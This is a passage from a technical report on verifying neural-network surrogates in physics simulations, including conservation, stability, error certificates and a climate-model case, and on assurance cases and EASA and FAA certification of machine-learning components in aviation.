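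Networks can also lack the features that make the best classical methods fast. *Machine learning and high accuracy* (2026) describes a learned preconditioner for gravity simulations that clearly beat a simple correction to a standard preconditioner. However, the learned preconditioner exchanges information only between nearby grid points, so it cannot remove large-scale errors as multigrid methods do, by also solving on coarser grids.

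Convergence proofs for learned solvers tend to be conditional. *Born-Preconditioned Learning for Iterative Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) proves that its method converges if every step shrinks the residual by at least a fixed factor, but training only improves the average step. Meng and colleagues describe a safer design in which the network's correction is a linear function of the conventional solver's last update. Once that solver has converged, its update is zero, so the correction is also zero and the right answer doesn't change.

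### What a small residual guarantees

Let e be the difference between the true x and the computed one. Then Ae = r, so e is at most |A⁻¹||r|. Since b = Ax, |b| is at most |A||x|. Combining the two gives

|e|/|x| ≤ κ × |r|/|b|, with κ = |A||A⁻¹|.

The relative error is at most the condition number times the relative residual. If the condition number is 10⁶ and the solver stops at a relative residual of 10⁻⁸, the answer can still be wrong by as much as 1%.

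Two equations are enough to reach this limit:

x₁ = 1 and 10⁻⁶ × x₂ = 0

The solution is (1, 0). If a network's initial guess is (1, 0.01), the relative residual is 10⁻⁸ and the solver accepts the guess without iterating, although it is 1% off. Starting from zero, the conjugate gradient method finds the exact answer in one step. In a structure, x₂ might be the movement of a part on a very soft spring, where a tiny unbalanced force corresponds to a large displacement.

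A learned guess is therefore safe only within the bound. To guarantee an error below 0.01% when the condition number κ is 10⁶, engineers must set the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁰. That is close to the practical limit, because double-precision arithmetic has rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, which the condition number also magnifies.

Nonlinear equations add another risk because they can have several solutions. A compressed column can buckle to the left or to the right, and both shapes have a residual of zero. The network's initial guess may determine which one the solver finds. A poor guess can also cause Newton's method, the usual solver for such problems, to diverge.

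### Conservation, symmetry, positivity and stability

A solver cannot correct errors in a learned closure by reducing the residual, because the closure is part of the equations being solved. A learned time-stepper has no solver to correct its errors. Engineers therefore have to check directly that these components obey the physics.

A quantity such as mass or energy is conserved when its total changes only by what enters or leaves the system. A model that loses 0.01% of the remaining simulated mass at each step would look almost perfect in a single-step test, but after 10,000 steps only 37% of the mass would be left (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

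Symmetry means that some changes to the input must change the output in a known way. If a model has no preferred direction, rotating the input wind field by 90 degrees should rotate the predicted flow by 90 degrees too. A network trained mostly on westerly winds may not do this. Positivity means that quantities such as the amount of rain in a cloud cannot fall below zero.

Stability concerns what happens to an error once the model has made it. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error δ:

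next error = g × error + δ

If each step multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error δ, the total error after 1,000 steps is about 100δ for g = 0.99, 1,000δ for g = 1 and 2.1 million δ for g = 1.01. Single-step accuracy measures δ, but g has far more influence on the error in a long run.

### Penalties, built-in constraints and corrections

Engineers can teach a network a physical law by adding a penalty to its training loss. Suppose the training data would lead a network to keep 98% of the mass in each step. With a penalty of weight λ, training minimizes

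(m − 0.98)² + λ(m − 1)²,

where m is the share it keeps. The minimum is at m = (0.98 + λ)/(1 + λ). A weight of 99 gives 0.9998, which still loses 86% of the mass in 10,000 steps. No finite weight gives exactly 1.

A model with a physical law built into its structure cannot violate that law. For example, suppose three cells in a row contain 5, 3 and 2 kg of water, and a network predicts the flow between neighbours rather than the new amounts. If it predicts that 0.4 kg flows from the first cell to the second and 0.1 kg from the second to the third, the new amounts are 4.6, 3.3 and 2.1 kg. The total stays at 10 kg for any predicted flows, apart from rounding, because each flow is subtracted from one cell and added to the next. However, a wrong prediction of 6 kg for the first flow would leave −1 kg in the first cell, so a separate constraint is needed to keep the amounts from going negative.

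A correction adjusts each prediction after the network makes it, and works with any network. Suppose three cells should hold 10 kg in total, but the network predicts 4.6, 3.3 and 1.9 kg, which add up to 9.8 kg. Multiplying each amount by 10/9.8 restores the total, but if only the third prediction was wrong, scaling makes the first two wrong as well. *Structure-Informed Neural Operators for Long-Time Prediction of Parametric Hamiltonian PDEs* (2026) uses a more general correction, which moves each prediction in chosen directions until conserved quantities match their values before the step.

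| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | None | Harder training and a weight to choose, but nothing extra in use |
| Built-in constraint | Exact, apart from rounding | A special design for each law, and lower accuracy if the law doesn't hold at that scale |
| Correction after each step | Exact for the corrected quantity | Extra computation at every step, and errors that move elsewhere |

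### Training failures of physics-informed neural networks

Physics-informed neural networks rely on penalties more than any other method does. The network takes a position and a time and returns the solution there. Its loss sums the residual of the governing equation at selected points and the errors in the boundary and initial conditions, so training needs no simulation data.

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained networks with a penalty for violating the equation of a wave that moves at constant speed without changing shape. The network learned the solution for slow waves, but at a speed of 30 its error was about 90%. When they trained first on slow waves and gradually raised the speed, the same kind of network reached an error of about 2%. The network could therefore represent the solution, but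 ordinary training with the penalty didn't find it.

Chuang and Barba (2022) reported similar trouble with fluid flow in *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations*. For a simple decaying vortex, the network needed about 32 hours of training to match a coarse conventional simulation that ran in less than 20 seconds. For flow past a cylinder, it predicted a steady stream and missed the vortices that a real cylinder sheds, even though its training loss included the physics.

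A neural PDE solver can have a low training loss and still be inaccurate. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) construct a function that is zero at every training point and rises to 1 between them. For the equation f = 0, this function has zero training error however many points there are, but it is wrong almost everywhere. They prove that the problem disappears if the network's slope stays below a fixed limit as the points become denser.

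### A cloud scheme that crashed a climate model

The climate model ICON divides the atmosphere into cells, in this case 80 km wide. Cloud droplets, ice crystals and rain form at far smaller scales, so a closure has to estimate their effect. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) replaced the conventional closure with a neural network. They trained it on 12 days of output from a global simulation with 5 km cells, after averaging that output to 80 km.

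For each cell, the network receives the pressure, the temperature and the amounts of six forms of water, from vapour to graupel (soft hail). It first classifies whether any cloud processes are active, because none are in 81% of cells. If any are, it predicts how fast the temperature and the six amounts change.

An earlier version had performed well in isolation, with an R² above 0.74, meaning that it reproduced more than 74% of the variation in test data. When it was coupled to ICON without a positivity limit, simulations crashed within days. Although the team had removed cases with negative amounts of water from the training data, the network still occasionally predicted slightly negative amounts, which the rest of the model couldn't handle.

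Setting negative amounts to zero during the simulation let it run for several years. A second limit kept the predicted changes within the range seen in training, and with both limits ICON ran for ten years. The limits typically acted on fewer than 0.1% of grid points per time step. The amount of training data mattered too:

| Training samples | R² in isolation | Stable when coupled |
|---|---|---|
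| 200,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 0.74 | At least 10 years |

R² hardly changes while the stable period grows from days to a decade, and a higher R² doesn't always mean a longer stable period. A smaller network with an R² of 0.713 was stable for two years, but a larger one with an R² of 0.722 was stable for only 1.3 years. Sarauer and colleagues give one duration per configuration, so the exact values could partly reflect chance.

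Preventing negative values can break conservation. Suppose a cell contains 0.02 grams of cloud water per kilogram of air, and the network predicts that 0.06 grams will evaporate. If the program sets the cloud water to zero but still adds 0.06 grams of vapour, it has created 0.04 grams of water. The team tried to enforce conservation in every cell by spreading any imbalance over all six forms of water. The simulation stayed stable, but clouds appeared at the wrong heights. The conventional scheme conserves water over a whole column of air, not within each cell, because rain falls from one cell to the next. The team therefore left this constraint out.

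A stable model can still be inaccurate. After tuning, both versions of ICON had a mismatch with observations of 0.14 for January. For July, the mismatch was 0.47 with the network and 0.21 with the conventional scheme. The network's 12 days of training data all came from January and February, which may explain the difference. Over ten years, the network reproduced the observed climate about as well as the conventional scheme and had two fewer parameters to tune.

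*A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) gives the usual reason why good components fail when coupled. The network's outputs push the climate model into states that were not in the training data. Engineers can train the network while it is coupled, but the usual method requires code that can calculate how each output depends on each weight, and the major climate models are not written this way.

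Components trained separately can still work when coupled to a climate model. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) reports a separately trained cloud-cover scheme that worked well in the ICON climate model after automatic retuning. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) coupled networks inspired by the winners of a public competition to another climate model. Many designs ran stably at low resolution, but they had nearly the same biases. Extra input variables improved every network when tested alone, but only some when coupled.

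### Error certificates

The residual bound for linear equations has a counterpart for networks that solve differential equations. Mukherjee and colleagues use verification software to find an upper limit on a network's residual over the whole domain, not just at the training points, and then multiply that limit by a stability constant that depends on the equation.

For Poisson's equation on a unit square, which describes, for example, the sag of a loaded membrane, the constant that multiplies the residual in the error bound is 1/8. The certified residual was 0.0321 and the boundary error 0.0000174, so the learned solution's error is at most 0.0321/8 + 0.0000174 = 0.0040. The actual error was 0.0018. Certifying the residual took 45 minutes, even though the exact solution is a one-line formula. The bounds are looser for equations whose solutions change rapidly. In the hardest version of a standard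 oscillator problem, they were 34 and 190 times the actual error for the two variables.

Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, certifies each output without examining the network. A circuit shows the principle. A 2-ohm resistor leads to a junction, from which a 1-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor lead to ground in parallel. The true resistance is 2.75 ohms. Two guesses, however poor, give limits on either side of it:

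1. Apply 1 volt and guess the voltage at the junction, say 0.3. The power would be 0.7²/2 + 0.3²/1 + 0.3²/3 = 0.365 watts. The real circuit always uses the least power, so the resistance is at least 1/0.365 = 2.74 ohms.
2. Send in 1 ampere and guess how it splits, say 0.7 and 0.3. The power would be 2 + 0.7² × 1 + 0.3² × 3 = 2.76 watts, so the resistance is at most 2.76 ohms.

The second limit holds only if the guess conserves charge. For example, guessed currents of 0.6 and 0.3 amperes would give 2.63 ohms, which is below the true value. Dovelos therefore represents the current in a form that conserves charge exactly.

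He applied the method to an electrode that touches heart tissue. For small networks that predict combinations of known solutions, it gave intervals at most 0.0021% wide within their training range. Outside that range, the intervals widened to between 0.3% and 25%, but all of them contained the true impedance. Conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the true impedance in none of the 14 tests outside the range.

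The certificates also helped identify networks that only seemed accurate. One neural operator predicted the voltage at every grid point with a typical error of 0.36 millivolts in a 1-volt field, but the impedance calculated from its output was 98–99% too low. Some grid cells were a nanometre thick, and an error of 0.1 millivolts across such a cell creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. The operator's certified intervals were valid but over a thousand times wider than the impedance, so they were useful only as a warning.

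The same checker caught five bugs that Dovelos had put into a conventional solver. All five versions converged as he refined the grid, so a grid study alone would not have revealed the bugs. The method currently covers one steady, linear problem, and it bounds the numerical error but not the difference between the equations and real tissue.

### Automatic return to a conventional solver

Where no certificate is available, a program can monitor the surrogate for signs of error and call the conventional solver when they appear, to keep the result accurate. The simplest scheme calls the solver at regular intervals, which *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* describes as a periodic reset. If the surrogate takes 90 of every 100 steps, the calculation can become at most ten times faster, however fast the surrogate is. *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for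 Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* (2025) trains a second model to determine when to call the solver.

Other schemes estimate the error directly. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) compares one long prediction with two predictions of half the length and calls the solver if they disagree. This check would miss a bias that both predictions share. *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs* (2022) uses a stronger check, based on a proven error bound. Its method tries a learned model first, then a simplified physical model and finally the full solver, and accepts a result only if the bound meets the tolerance.

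Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, track the residual over time:

new estimate = a × (residual/solution size) + (1 − a) × old estimate

With a = 0.1, a single bad step has little effect, but a lasting rise triggers the solver for a fixed number of steps. In the first test problem, the correlation between the estimate and the true error was above 0.95 in every test case. For a two-dimensional flow, the solver alone took 1,488 seconds, the network took 0.9 seconds, and the combination took 817 seconds. On the simplest problem, the combination was slower than the solver alone.

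The solver prevents new errors but doesn't necessarily remove existing ones. If a network has lost 5% of the mass, the solver will conserve the remaining 95%. Roy and colleagues designed their switching threshold for systems in which friction or diffusion makes the solution decay. Their error analysis excludes the average over the domain, which is where lost mass would appear.

*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) measured this kind of drift in a simulation of a collapsing star. A neural network replaced the calculation of how neutrinos interact with matter, and a check sent unfamiliar cells back to the exact method. In one run the exact method handled 99.88% of the cells. The simulation never crashed, but after 6,000 steps the central density was 19.9% too low.

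The check also removed any gain in speed. It took 39% as long as an exact calculation and sent 96.8% of cells back to be calculated exactly. For the rest, the network took 17% as long as the exact calculation. This part of the program therefore took 0.391 + 0.968 + 0.032 × 0.17 = 1.36 times its original computing time. A better network barely helped, because the simulation had already moved far from the training data. Even a perfect network that took no time would have made the whole simulation only about 1.2 times faster, since this part accounted for 17% of the running time.

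### A test sequence

Each test below can reveal faults that the previous ones miss, and the cheapest come first.

1. **Component alone.** Test the network on whole simulations kept out of training. Check conservation, positivity and symmetry as well as average error, and compare the error with the size of the true change per step. One of Thümmler and Kuroda's networks had an R² of 0.98 for its best-predicted output but ended the simulation in two steps. Its errors in energy were about 5,500 times larger than the typical true change. Calculating the energy from other predicted quantities, as the conventional program does, extended the run to 102 steps.

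2. **Coupled short run.** Start the hybrid and the conventional model from the same state and compare them step by step. Record the totals of conserved quantities and how often each limit acts. In ICON, a run of a few days was enough to show that the network needed a positivity limit.

3. **Long run.** Run the model for at least as long as its intended use, with several networks trained from different random starts. Use the program that will go into service. Thümmler and Kuroda ran identical weights through two versions of the code that agreed to about 15 decimal places. One run passed 2,000 steps and the other ended at step 293. Compare averages and totals with the conventional model too, since a run can drift without crashing.

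4. **Extreme forcing.** Push the model beyond the conditions in its training data, for example with an ocean 4°C warmer for a climate model. The decade-long ICON runs used prescribed sea temperatures, so they provide little evidence about a much warmer climate. The conventional model can serve as a reference if its own equations still hold under those conditions.

5. **Refined grid.** Halve the grid spacing and repeat the coupled run. A closure trained for 80 km cells represents everything smaller than 80 km. On a 40 km grid, the solver calculates some of those motions itself, so the unchanged closure would count them twice. Engineers then have to retrain the closure or include the grid spacing among its inputs. Components without this problem can fail as well. On data from a finer grid, the R² of Thümmler and Kuroda's network for changes in energy fell from at least 0.87 to between 0.06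 and 0.32.

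## Building the assurance case and obtaining approval

By this stage, a team may have thousands of pages of hazard assessments, test results, proofs and monitor trials. An assurance case is a structured argument that uses this evidence to show that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. The team writes it partly to find gaps in its own work. An approval authority then decides whether the evidence is enough, though its rules for learned components are still incomplete. The numbers for the detector are again invented.

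### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) advocate deductive steps, in which a claim must be true if all the claims and evidence supporting it are true. For example, passing a test does not imply that a detector will rarely miss an aircraft in service. To make that step deductive, the team must add a claim that the test encounters match those in service. A reviewer can then look for defeaters of that specific claim.

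Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases fit modern AI poorly because developers discover a model's abilities after training, often have no correct answers to test against, and may depend on a supplier who changes the model without notice. These problems mainly affect large generative models. The detector has one narrow task, GPS loggers supply the correct answers, and its weights stay fixed.

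### A short case for the traffic detector

The top claim is that the traffic display is acceptably safe as an aid to a pilot who flies within the detector's operational design domain. It rests on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One missed encounter in 1,000 is an acceptable limit | Hazard assessment and traffic data | Pilots stay as alert as they would be without the display | Pilots look out less |
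| 2. The network and tracker miss at most 8 encounters in 10,000 | 3,744 test encounters without a miss | Test encounters match those in service | The test left out a difficult condition |
| 3. Camera and computer faults cause at most 2 misses in 10,000 | Failure records for the hardware | Crews clean the lens before each flight | Insects hit the lens after take-off |
| 4. The installed network behaves like the tested one | Comparison of outputs on the aircraft's processor | Both use the same weights | Compression changed some outputs |
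| 5. False alerts stay within their limit | Recorded flights without traffic | The recordings include take-offs and landings | Birds gather near some airfields |

The misses allowed in sub-claims 2 and 3 add up to the 10 in 10,000 in sub-claim 1. Doubts also add up, so an assessor with a 5% doubt about each of the five sub-claims could have as much as a 25% doubt about the top claim.

### Attacking the weakest link

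Sub-claim 2 looks strong because 3,744 encounters without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 0.0008. But suppose the team flew all of them between April and October, so none had low sun over snow. That condition makes up 1% of encounters in service, and the test says nothing about it. In the worst case, the detector misses every such aircraft:

0.99 × 0.0008 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0108

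This is more than 13 times the allowance. The team could repair the argument by testing in winter. If it allows a miss rate of 1% in low sun over snow, that condition uses 0.0001 of the allowance and leaves 0.0007 for all other conditions. Both limits have to hold, so the team needs 97.5% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the pair. This takes 368 encounters in low sun over snow and 5,216 in other conditions, all without a miss. If the detector misses 5% of aircraft in low sun over snow, the team should expect about 18 misses in the 368 encounters, and the claim will fail.

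The other repair is to exclude low sun over snow from the domain. The system can calculate the sun's position from time and location, obtain snow cover from weather data, and tell the pilot when detection is unavailable. The hazard assessment rates a reported loss of detection as less severe than an unannounced miss. But the case then needs a sixth sub-claim, that the switch-off works, and the pilot loses the detector in the conditions where white gliders are hardest to see.

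### AMLAS stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for building such a case while the team develops the model. It has six stages:

1. Safety assurance scoping. The team uses the system's hazards, architecture and environment to decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet. The wording doesn't depend on the technology. In the guidance's driving example, the component has to identify pedestrians at a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away.
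2. Safety requirements. The team turns these into requirements that it can measure on the model's output. In the same example, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
3. Data management. The team writes data requirements, collects separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and checks them against the requirements.
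4. Model learning. Developers train candidate models, test them on the internal test data and record why they chose one.
5. Model verification. The team checks the chosen model against the safety requirements, using data that played no part in its development.
6. Model deployment. The team integrates the model with the sensors and other software and tests the result in operating scenarios.

In each stage, the team also fills in an argument pattern, a ready-made outline of claims and the evidence each claim needs. If stage 5 fails, the team may have to return to the data or even to the requirements.

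The second stage is easy to get wrong. A network that never draws a box satisfies the 10% rule, so the rule must be paired with a limit on missed pedestrians. A similar mistake for the detector would be to limit misses per image when the hazard depends on misses per encounter.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that recognises pedestrians for emergency braking. The process requires 34 pieces of safety evidence, which is a lot of work for a demonstration that runs in a simulator under deliberately simple conditions.

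AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its top claim is that the component meets its assigned requirements in the defined environment. The correctness of those requirements is an explicit assumption that the safety case for the whole system has to justify. A team could therefore complete all six stages for the detector and still have an unsafe product, because none of the stages tests whether one miss in a thousand is acceptable.

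### Bloomfield and Rushby's criticisms

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI assurance with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls. They worry that AI developers define the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that would justify strong conclusions about behaviour. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention has shifted from the safe use of AI to safe AI, and that it should shift the other way.

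The pilot in sub-claim 1 shows why the boundary matters. Suppose pilots without the display overlook 40% of intruders, and pilots who have become used to it overlook 60% of those it doesn't show. Suppose also that 5% of encounters happen outside the domain, for instance at dusk, when the display shows nothing. The share of intruders that nobody notices is then

0.95 × 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0306

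The display cuts the share of intruders that go unnoticed from 40% to about 3%. But 98% of the remaining unnoticed intruders come from encounters outside the domain, so a better network would hardly change the total. Training pilots to look out at dusk would reduce it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient evidence when engineers need very high confidence in a system. Engineers must also thoroughly understand how its critical components work, which Bloomfield and Rushby, in the 2024 version of the report, treat as nearly impossible to do completely for machine learning. They therefore want designers to trust learned components as little as possible and to guard them with simpler ones.

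AMLAS partly addresses the complaint about boundaries, because the team starts from the system's hazards and considers the people who supervise the model. Engineers at Collins Aerospace would dispute the need to understand the network. Ford, who described the company's altitude adviser, says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". He adds that pilots care whether the feature works and whether it alerts them when it fails.

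Ford's reply is convincing for an altitude adviser, whose behaviour engineers can compare with an exact algorithm. It is weaker for a traffic detector, which gives no alert when it misses an aircraft. It fails for functions that need 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, because no feasible test of behaviour can demonstrate that rate. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their own remedy, a guard, may itself need machine learning if it has to perceive other traffic.

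### Learning assurance and the W-shaped lifecycle

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to individual pieces of software, then up the other side, testing first the pieces and finally the whole. A learned component doesn't fit this process because its detailed behaviour comes from data that the process has no step for examining.

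EASA's approach is learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers all planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise, and withstand disturbances.

The W-shaped lifecycle adds a second V to the usual V-shaped development process to cover machine learning. The team defines the component's requirements, prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it. Engineers then convert the trained model into software for the aircraft, verify that version and return to the ordinary system tests. Daedalean says the W came from its joint research with EASA. It later worked with the FAA on a 2022 report that examined whether the process would suit American certification and included flight tests of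 a camera-based landing aid.

EASA's guidance breaks learning assurance into numbered objectives, including these:

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | Evidence for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data meet defined quality requirements | Label checks against GPS loggers |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The model meets suitable performance measures on independent data | Misses per encounter on flights kept out of training |
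| LM-03 | The training tools are identified, and qualified if the applicant relies on them | A record of software versions and hardware |
| LM-04 | Performance on new inputs stays within a quantified bound | A statistical limit on the miss rate |
| LM-06 | Conversion for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade the model | The same test images run on both versions |

LM-04 is the hardest to meet from theory. For a family of H possible models, a standard bound says that with probability 1 − δ the error rate on new inputs exceeds the error rate on n training examples by at most

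√[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

A network with a million 8-bit weights has H = 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln H is about 5.5 million. To reduce the gap to one percentage point with 95% confidence, the team would need about 28 billion training images. If it tests one finished network on data kept out of training, H is 1 and the same formula gives about 15,000 images. Both figures assume independent images from the same distribution as in service. So in practice, the bound for a large network has to come mainly from testing.

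EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training tools and to verify the fixed model that will fly. That model still needs a check after installation because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, examining software and hardware items separately cannot confirm that it is faithful to the trained model.

### EASA's standards-first route

EASA began with general guidance and is now turning it into rules. Its guidance depends on how the system shares work with people, which EASA divides into four AI levels:

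| AI level | Role of the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without user interaction or any link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person who gathers information or makes decisions |
| 2 | Cooperates with a person and can decide or act automatically under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The AI level is separate from the design assurance level. For example, PilotEye, a camera-based traffic display, is at AI level 1, and its developers are aiming for design assurance level C.

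EASA will initially accept only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes design assurance levels A and B, because experience is limited and the industry has no accepted assurance methods for them. A learned component doesn't get a lower assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system. This could make it less attractive to put a highly assured monitor around a less assured network.

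Until the rules exist, applicants agree on special conditions with EASA for each project. EASA says it already uses its guidance this way in certification projects.

The same approach to risk applies to tools engineers use on the ground, such as the bracket surrogate. EASA proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A team that reruns the simulation on the chosen bracket and tests a physical part therefore needs only a short assurance case for the surrogate. If the team sends the surrogate's design straight to manufacture, it needs evidence for the surrogate in proportion to the harm a broken bracket could cause.

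### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA learns from individual applications first and expects general standards to follow. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours existing procedures, small steps and functions whose failure would do little harm. It distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" models, which keep changing, and will begin with learned models. When a project raises an issue that existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an Issue Paper.

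The FAA's objection to the draft industry standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is that it concentrates on the development process and says too little about the model that will fly. It wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the deployed model:

- Precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data.
- Behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain.
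- Expected error in use.
- A statistical level of confidence in the output.
- Sensitivity to small changes in the input.
- Completeness of the data across all valid inputs.

The objection is strong. If a team trains the same network ten times from different random starting weights, the process evidence is identical for all ten, yet one may miss three times as many aircraft as another. Only tests of the chosen network can reveal the difference. But tests will not expose a shortcut like the snow in the bear photographs if the test data contain the same shortcut. A review of how the team collected the data might. An approval therefore needs both kinds of evidence. The two authorities differ less than their descriptions suggest, since EASA also asks for performance tests and the FAA also asks for complete data.

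In research sponsored by the FAA, Paul and colleagues organise the evidence in a third way. They build their assurance case for runway alignment on the Overarching Properties, which replace a long list of prescribed activities with three claims: the intended behaviour is right, the system carries it out correctly, and anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last claim is the difficult one for a neural network, because nobody can separate the weights that serve the intended behaviour from the rest.

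A manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics makers, warn that the extra work could make learned systems uneconomic. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings.

### The Collins cruise-level network

Recommended Cruise Level, Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, is at design assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Its network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation.

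According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The white paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins prepared them, and which tools and settings it used in training. It included test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements.

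The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, which specifies how this evidence can satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. They recorded it in an approved Issue Paper that applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The network still had to undergo all the usual assurance work, even though it was only part of the software.

The FAA's six characteristics could lead to requirements like these for an altitude adviser (the figures are illustrations, not Collins's):

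| Characteristic | Possible requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Same altitude as the algorithm in 99% of cases | 160,000 comparisons, with 20 values for each of four inputs |
| Behaviour | No advice if the aircraft's weight is outside the valid range | Tests on both sides of each limit |
| Expected error | Average extra fuel below 0.2% | Recalculation of recorded flights |
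| Confidence | 95% confidence that fewer than 1 flight in 1,000 gets advice more than 2,000 feet off | 2,995 randomly chosen flights without such an error |
| Sensitivity | A change of 100 kg moves the advice by at most 1,000 feet | Repeated runs with slightly different weights |
| Data completeness | Training data in every combination of weight and temperature bands | A count of examples per combination |

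Nearly all of this evidence is easy to produce because the original algorithm provides the correct outputs. The Collins agreement is therefore good evidence that existing procedures can handle a small network at level D, but weak evidence that they can handle camera-based systems at level C. It is also an agreement on method, not approval of a finished product.

### The position in December 2026

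EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain general specifications for systems that assist or cooperate with people. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular fields of aviation.

EASA released Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In early December, its document page still listed the issue as "proposed".

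The industry standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the committee worked through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first issue will cover only fixed models trained on labelled examples, up to design assurance level C, and will exclude cybersecurity and human factors. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, should follow in mid-2027.

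PilotEye's approval has slipped repeatedly. Avidyne applied for it in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that Daedalean initially expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025. Daedalean later expected it by the end of 2025. In October 2025, AOPA reported that the project had passed two of its four audits and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. No report of PilotEye's certification had appeared by early December 2026.

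The Dutch drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026. Aerospace Testing International reported that civil work would continue but that Daedalean's former chief executive would run Destinus's military programmes. The acquisition may have changed the project's priority, though the delays began well before it.

Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun alerting as a likely first AI application to be certified, ahead of traffic detection. Such a system warns pilots when the remaining runway may be too short to stop. In July 2026, EASA approved one from Embraer for its E-Jet E2 airliners, as Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reported. The article describes calculations from speed, weight, flap setting, braking ability and runway condition, but doesn't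 mention machine learning. Conventional software can do these calculations, so the approval doesn't count as a first for AI. Researchers do study learned versions, and *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses one as its example for formal proofs.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for high-risk systems, including AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product. Under the original text, the requirements for such products were to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the amended text before planning around either date.

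Neither date is a direct deadline for aircraft. The Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to products such as lifts, but it affects aviation indirectly, through changes to aviation law. Article 108 requires future aviation rules to take those requirements into account, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response. The relevant date for the detector's developers is therefore when EASA's own rules take effect.

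### Cars, industrial plant and nuclear power

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't capable enough, such as when it misses a pedestrian in fog. Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument backed by evidence about data, training and testing. In the United States, however, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to agree on a means of compliance before sale.

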